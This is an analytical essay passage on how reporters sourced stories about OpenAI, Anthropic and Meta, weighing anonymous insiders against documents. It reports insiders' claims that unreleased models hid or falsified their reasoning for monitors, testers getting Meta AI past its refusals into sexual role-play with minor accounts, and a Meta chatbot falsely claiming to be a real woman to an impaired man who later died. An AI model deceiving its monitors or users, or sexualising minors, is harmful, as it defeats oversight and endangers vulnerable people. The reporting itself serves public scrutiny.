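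People who accept the incidents can still disagree about their significance. Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft board member and OpenAI investor, told The New Yorker that he had looked for embezzlement or sexual harassment behind Altman's firing and "just found nothing". A former partner of his at the start-up investor Y Combinator defended Altman to Hagey as moral but "conflict avoidant", and said he sometimes moves so fast that he breaks trust. Farrow praised Hagey's and Hao's work in the interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, but thought there had still been no definitive understanding of why the board acted.

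### Praise, criticism and a wrong number

Before Hao's book came out, Altman posted that OpenAI had taken part in only two of the coming books, Hagey's and one by Ashlee Vance, and that some people were "so intent on twisting things". He did not name Hao or identify an error. Hao's book later won the National Book Critics Circle Award for nonfiction, according to Wikipedia's article on *Empire of AI*, and TIME put Hao on its 2025 list of influential people in AI.

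Transformer called her reporting "exemplary" but her arguments "scatter-shot and often flimsy". Its reviewer objected that she dismissed artificial general intelligence because nobody can define intelligence cleanly, although OpenAI defines the technology by the work it could do. The reviewer also found her comparisons of the AI industry to slavery and colonialism distasteful. A reader could accept all these objections to her opinions and still believe her account of the firing.

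The book contained a serious factual error in a chapter on the environment. Hao wrote that a data centre Google proposed in Cerrillos, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the area's 88,000 residents. Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, showed that this could not be right, because Hao's figure for the residents came to less than a fifth of a litre per person per day, and an adult needs at least two litres just to drink.

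Hao (2025) traced the mistake to a Chilean government document that gave cubic meters as litres, a difference of a factor of 1,000. The corrected sum is:

- **Data centre:** 169 litres a second, or about 5.33 billion litres a year.
- **Residents:** about 5.10 billion litres in 2019.
- **Ratio:** 1.045, where the book had 1,045.

Hao now writes that the data centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos". Masley had also objected that 169 litres a second was the most Google could draw, and estimated from a Google site in Oregon that real use would be about a fifth of that. Hao kept the maximum because there is no agreed way to reduce it for a data centre that hasn't been built. Both positions are defensible as long as readers know that the figure is a maximum.

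She corrected a second passage, in which she had written that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of water a year by 2027. That was the projected withdrawal, most of which returns to its source, and the study she cited put consumption at about a tenth as much. Hao took full responsibility for the Cerrillos error and admitted that a sense-check would have caught it. Masley commended her for the corrections. WIRED (2025) pointed out that more water than a town uses is still a lot for one facility to request, especially in a drought. Google had dropped the project in 2024, after a court ordered it to reconsider the effects of climate change on the local aquifer.

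None of this bears directly on the insider reporting. The Cerrillos figure came from one public document with the wrong unit, while the account of the firing rests on many witnesses and has since held up when compared with sworn testimony. The error does show that Hao's checking could fail. Masley found it because she had printed her arithmetic in the endnotes, but readers can't check an anonymous executive's memory of a meeting that way.

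### More than two dozen sources at Axios

In *AI employees sound alarm*, published by Axios on November 24, Mills (2026) reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources "familiar with the internal debates" told her that these models were far more powerful than the public ones and were "difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests". Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

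An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. Anthropic also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. In these statements, neither company disputed what Mills reported about employees' fears.

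Readers can check parts of the story. Both companies have shown results from unreleased models, including Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed in August an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily. But Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to release, so the fact that a model is unreleased doesn't necessarily mean it frightened its makers.

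Some insiders have also expressed similar fears under their own names. Fortune (2026) reported in September on the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Marks, who said that companies had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" and that more senior employees were more worried. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote publicly that month that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". These statements make it plausible that the worry is widespread, but they don't establish that a particular model failed a particular containment test.

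That claim is the most alarming one in the article and the hardest to check. Mills does not name the models or describe the tests, and a reader cannot tell how many sources supported the account of hidden reasoning. It is also unclear how many of her sources work at either company, since she spoke to people outside them too. "Many employees" could mean a few dozen or a majority. One researcher she quotes predicted that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", but according to the article, internal models have not yet reached that point.

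The sources had good reason to stay anonymous, because OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers less than two months earlier in a dispute over sensitive information. But because they are anonymous, outsiders cannot judge their motives. A researcher who wants a pause and a manager who wants the company's models to sound formidable could both tell a reporter that the newest model is too powerful to release.

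## Internal Meta documents reported by Jeff Horwitz

Jeff Horwitz has based his main stories about Meta on documents that the company's staff wrote. Once a company admits that a document is real, readers don't have to trust an unnamed source's memory, and the source can stay anonymous. The OpenAI contracts that Piper published had the same advantage. But unlike a contract, which binds the people who sign it, an internal memo may be a draft, an estimate or one team's opinion. Meta has repeatedly accepted that a memo was genuine but disputed what it meant.

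### The Facebook Files

Horwitz was covering Facebook for The Wall Street Journal in late 2020 when he contacted Frances Haugen, a product manager on the company's civic integrity team. Over the following months she photographed thousands of pages of research, presentations and staff discussions from Facebook's internal network. She left the company in May 2021, and the Journal began publishing the Facebook Files that September. One article reported that Facebook's researchers had found Instagram harmful to some teenage girls.

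Haugen was anonymous until she gave her name on the television programme *60 Minutes* in October 2021. She testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later. Because she had come forward, senators could ask her what the documents meant and how she had chosen them. She also filed complaints with the SEC and gave the documents to Congress, and a group of other news organisations then reported on them. Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021.

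### Hundreds of test conversations

Horwitz's first big AI story, *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users*, appeared in The Wall Street Journal on April 26, 2025. It began when insiders told the paper that staff in several departments were worried about Meta's companion chatbots, which chat with users in the role of a friend, a celebrity or an invented character.

According to these people, Meta's chatbots were harder to provoke than their rivals in a 2023 hacking contest, but also duller. Product managers then told staff that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was upset that the team was being too cautious. Meta later exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. Staff warned that this would give adults access to sexualised underage characters, and give minors access to bots that would engage in sexual fantasy. One employee wrote that "within a few prompts,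 the AI will violate its rules", even if the user claimed to be 13.

The Journal tested the warnings in hundreds of conversations over several months. Some test accounts were registered as belonging to 13-year-olds. Meta AI, the company's main assistant, engaged in sexual role-play with these accounts even when the tester began by giving an age and school grade. In one conversation, it used the licensed voice of the actor John Cena for a graphic scenario with a user who had identified as a 14-year-old girl. Meta AI often refused at first or changed the subject, but testers could regularly get past this by asking it to return to the earlier scene.

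Meta called the testing manipulative and unrepresentative, and a spokesman said the use was "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". The criticism was fair about frequency, because reporters who set out to provoke a chatbot can't show how many real teenagers have had such conversations. But they can show that a safeguard fails, and technology companies run similar tests on their own products for that purpose. Meta's safety staff had reached many of the same conclusions, and some user-built characters steered conversations towards sex themselves. Nusca (2025) pointed out in *Meta changes AI chatbots after report* that Meta did not deny the behaviour.

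After the Journal shared its findings but before it published the article, Meta also blocked sexual role-play with Meta AI for accounts registered to minors and sharply limited explicit audio in celebrity voices. In the last days before publication, however, the Journal found that Meta AI still often allowed such role-play when a user said they were underage.

Politicians reacted quickly. In an April 29 letter from Senator Blackburn's office (2025), senators told Zuckerberg they were "appalled". On May 27 the attorneys general of 28 states asked Meta whether it had removed safeguards and whether minors could still access sexual role-play. Their letter, published by the South Carolina Attorney General's Office (2025), cites Horwitz's article in 22 of its 26 footnotes. The states had little evidence of their own at that point.

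### The chatbot rulebook

Horwitz moved to Reuters that summer and published two reports on August 14, 2025, which The Pulitzer Prizes later republished in full. One concerned "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out what Meta's chatbots were allowed to produce. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

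| Subject | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Children | "Romantic or sensual" conversation; describing a child as attractive | Describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable |
| Race | A paragraph arguing that Black people are "dumber than white people" | Hate speech in general |
| Health | Telling someone that healing crystals are a typical treatment for advanced colon cancer | Definitive advice using words such as "I recommend" |
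| Public figures | A false story that a living British royal has a sexually transmitted infection, with a disclaimer | Nude images of Taylor Swift |
| Violent images | Adults being punched or kicked | Death or gore |

The staff and contractors who trained Meta's models used the document as a reference. An entry that Horwitz described to Hendrix (2025) in *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* contained a sample prompt, an acceptable reply and the reason it was acceptable. A contractor checking a chatbot's answer about cancer and crystals, for instance, would find the matching example, see that it was acceptable because there was "no policy requirement for information to be accurate", and pass the answer. Nobody would then adjust the model to stop it from repeating that answer. The same procedure applied to romantic replies to children.

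An "acceptable" reply was therefore one that needed no correction, not necessarily one that Meta wanted its chatbots to give. The document stated that its examples were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". The rules also don't show how often chatbots produced such replies. The Journal's tests are better evidence of what the chatbots did, and the rulebook helps explain why training had not stopped it.

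Meta spokesman Andy Stone confirmed that the document was authentic but called the examples involving children "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". That is hard to reconcile with the list of people who had approved the document, though they may have done so without reading every example in its 200 pages.

### A death in New Jersey

The second report was about Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef who had suffered a stroke and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. He had been chatting on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot character that Meta had created. The chatbot flirted with him, repeatedly told him it was a real woman, and gave him a New York address and a door code. On the evening of March 25, 2025, he hurried out to catch a train to New York, fell near a car park and injured his head and neck. He died three days later.

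Wongbandue's family gave Horwitz the full transcript of his chat with the chatbot, which is only about a thousand words long. It began with a warning that AI had generated the messages and that some might be inaccurate, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed the warning off the screen. The rulebook did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing meetings. Horwitz acknowledged to Hendrix that the death involved "a lot of bad luck", and nobody can know whether a stricter rule would have kept Wongbandue at home. His daughter thought he would probably not have believed the woman was real if the chatbot had not told him so.

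Meta declined to comment on the death. A Reuters reporter found that Big sis Billie was still flirting with users four months after the death, and the chatbot suggested a date at a real bar in Manhattan.

### What Horwitz has kept private

When Hendrix asked where the rulebook came from, Horwitz explained what it was and who used it, but not how he got it. He said that the chatbot project had spanned his two employers. Reuters wrote only that it had seen the document, and attributed other details to current and former employees who had worked on the chatbots. Two of them described Zuckerberg scolding managers for moving too cautiously.

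Meta confirmed that the rulebook was real, so Horwitz could prove his main claim without exposing his source. Contractors used the rulebook as well as staff, so more people could have supplied it, which makes the source harder to find. But nobody can question this source as senators questioned Haugen, and readers cannot tell whether the source had other documents that would have made Meta look better.

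### What Meta changed, and when

In response to questions Horwitz sent in early August 2025, Meta removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and role-play romantically with children. Stone admitted that the company had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. Meta kept the provisions that allowed chatbots to role-play romantically with adults and produce false information, and it declined to give Reuters the revised rulebook.

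The government actions that followed had several causes. Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation the day after the Reuters reports. On September 8, Senator Markey (2025) asked Zuckerberg for the rulebook and repeated his 2023 call to bar minors from Meta's chatbots. The same month, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Meta and six other companies to provide information about companion chatbots.

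In October, Mosseri and Wang (2025) announced in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* that parents would be able to turn off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters. Fortune (2025) noted that parents would not be able to turn off the Meta AI assistant.

Meta went further on January 23, 2026, announcing that it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters worldwide until a new version was ready, according to Reuters' *Meta halts teens’ access to AI characters globally* (2026). A spokesperson quoted in Ammon News' *Meta is stopping teens from chatting with its AI characters* said Meta did not want to build parental controls twice, for the old characters and the new ones. But Fortune (2026) noted that the announcement came days before a child-safety trial in New Mexico, and that Meta gave no date for the characters' return.

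The official reason may be true, but Meta could have left the old characters running while it built the new ones. Pressure from the trial and politicians probably contributed. The suspension also did not cover Meta's main assistant, the product at the centre of the Journal's tests. According to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters*, teenagers could still use the assistant, which Meta said already had age-appropriate protections.

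### Emails released in New Mexico

Three days later, a court filing made internal Meta emails about the chatbots public. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had obtained them through discovery, the process in which each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents. The emails made it possible to partly check what unnamed insiders had told Horwitz.

The internal documents supported what Horwitz's sources said about the staff warnings. LexisNexis' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* quotes Meta's head of child safety policy, who wrote in January 2024 that letting adults create romantic companions under 18 was not "advisable or defensible". Another employee wrote in March 2024 that staff had pushed hard for parental controls but managers had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

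Other messages were more favorable to Zuckerberg. According to one, he wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers and to stop adults from using underage characters for romance. The filing contained nothing he had written, and Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking documents".

The emails also cast doubt on part of Meta's claim that the rulebook's passages about children were a mistake. In March 2024 two employees discussed work on "Romance AI chatbots" that users under 18 would be allowed to use, so it is unlikely that romance with teenagers got into the rulebook by accident. The exchange doesn't show that any executive approved the most shocking example, in which a chatbot admired the body of an eight-year-old.

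### The cases in late 2026

New Mexico won its case against Meta, which Torrez filed in 2023 after his office ran an undercover investigation with a fake profile of a 13-year-old girl. Horwitz's chatbot stories did not prompt the suit, because Meta had not yet released the companions. Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids* reported that a jury had awarded $375 million over the mental health harms that Meta concealed. On August 6, 2026, a judge found that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta Ordered to Pay $567 Million in New Mexico* (2026). Meta said it would appeal.

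A much larger settlement followed on August 26. The California Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) that Meta would pay the states up to $17 billion over ten years, if the court approved. Users under 18 would get a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent could lift. A day later, Ortutay, Chan and Huamani (2026) put the maximum at $18 billion in *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states*.

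This settlement stems more from the Facebook Files than from the AI stories. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) recounts that the states' investigation followed newspaper reports about Instagram's harm to teenagers, and that the Journal's reports came first. The settlement came five years after Haugen's documents, and the terms California listed do not mention AI chatbots.

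State attorneys general may turn to chatbots next. On the day of the Meta settlement, Colorado's attorney general said that chatbots "pose a comparable concern", according to *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement* (Whitford and Miller, 2026). Two months later, nearly every state attorney general was urging Congress to pass stronger online protections for minors, according to Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*.

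### Scam advertising and the Pulitzer Prize

Horwitz used the same method in late 2025 to report on scam advertising. Documents that Reuters said came from "multiple sources" showed that Meta had projected it would earn about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta banned advertisers only when its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged other likely scammers higher rates. Stone replied that the documents gave "a selective view that distorts Meta's approach", and that the 10% estimate was too high because it included many legitimate ads. Reporters who have only some of a company's documents are always open to that objection, but Meta could have answered it with better numbers, and Stone declined to give an updated figure. Horwitz also tested Meta's defences by buying ads that promised a 10% weekly return. They reached more than 20,000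 users before he told the people who responded that he was a reporter.

In 2026 Horwitz and his Reuters colleague Engen Tham won the Pulitzer Prize for beat reporting. The Pulitzer Prizes honoured their work on Meta's "willingness to expose users, including children, to scams and AI manipulation". The winning entry included both chatbot reports of August 14 and four articles on scam ads. Tham, who is based in Shanghai, co-wrote the article about Meta's advertisers in China.
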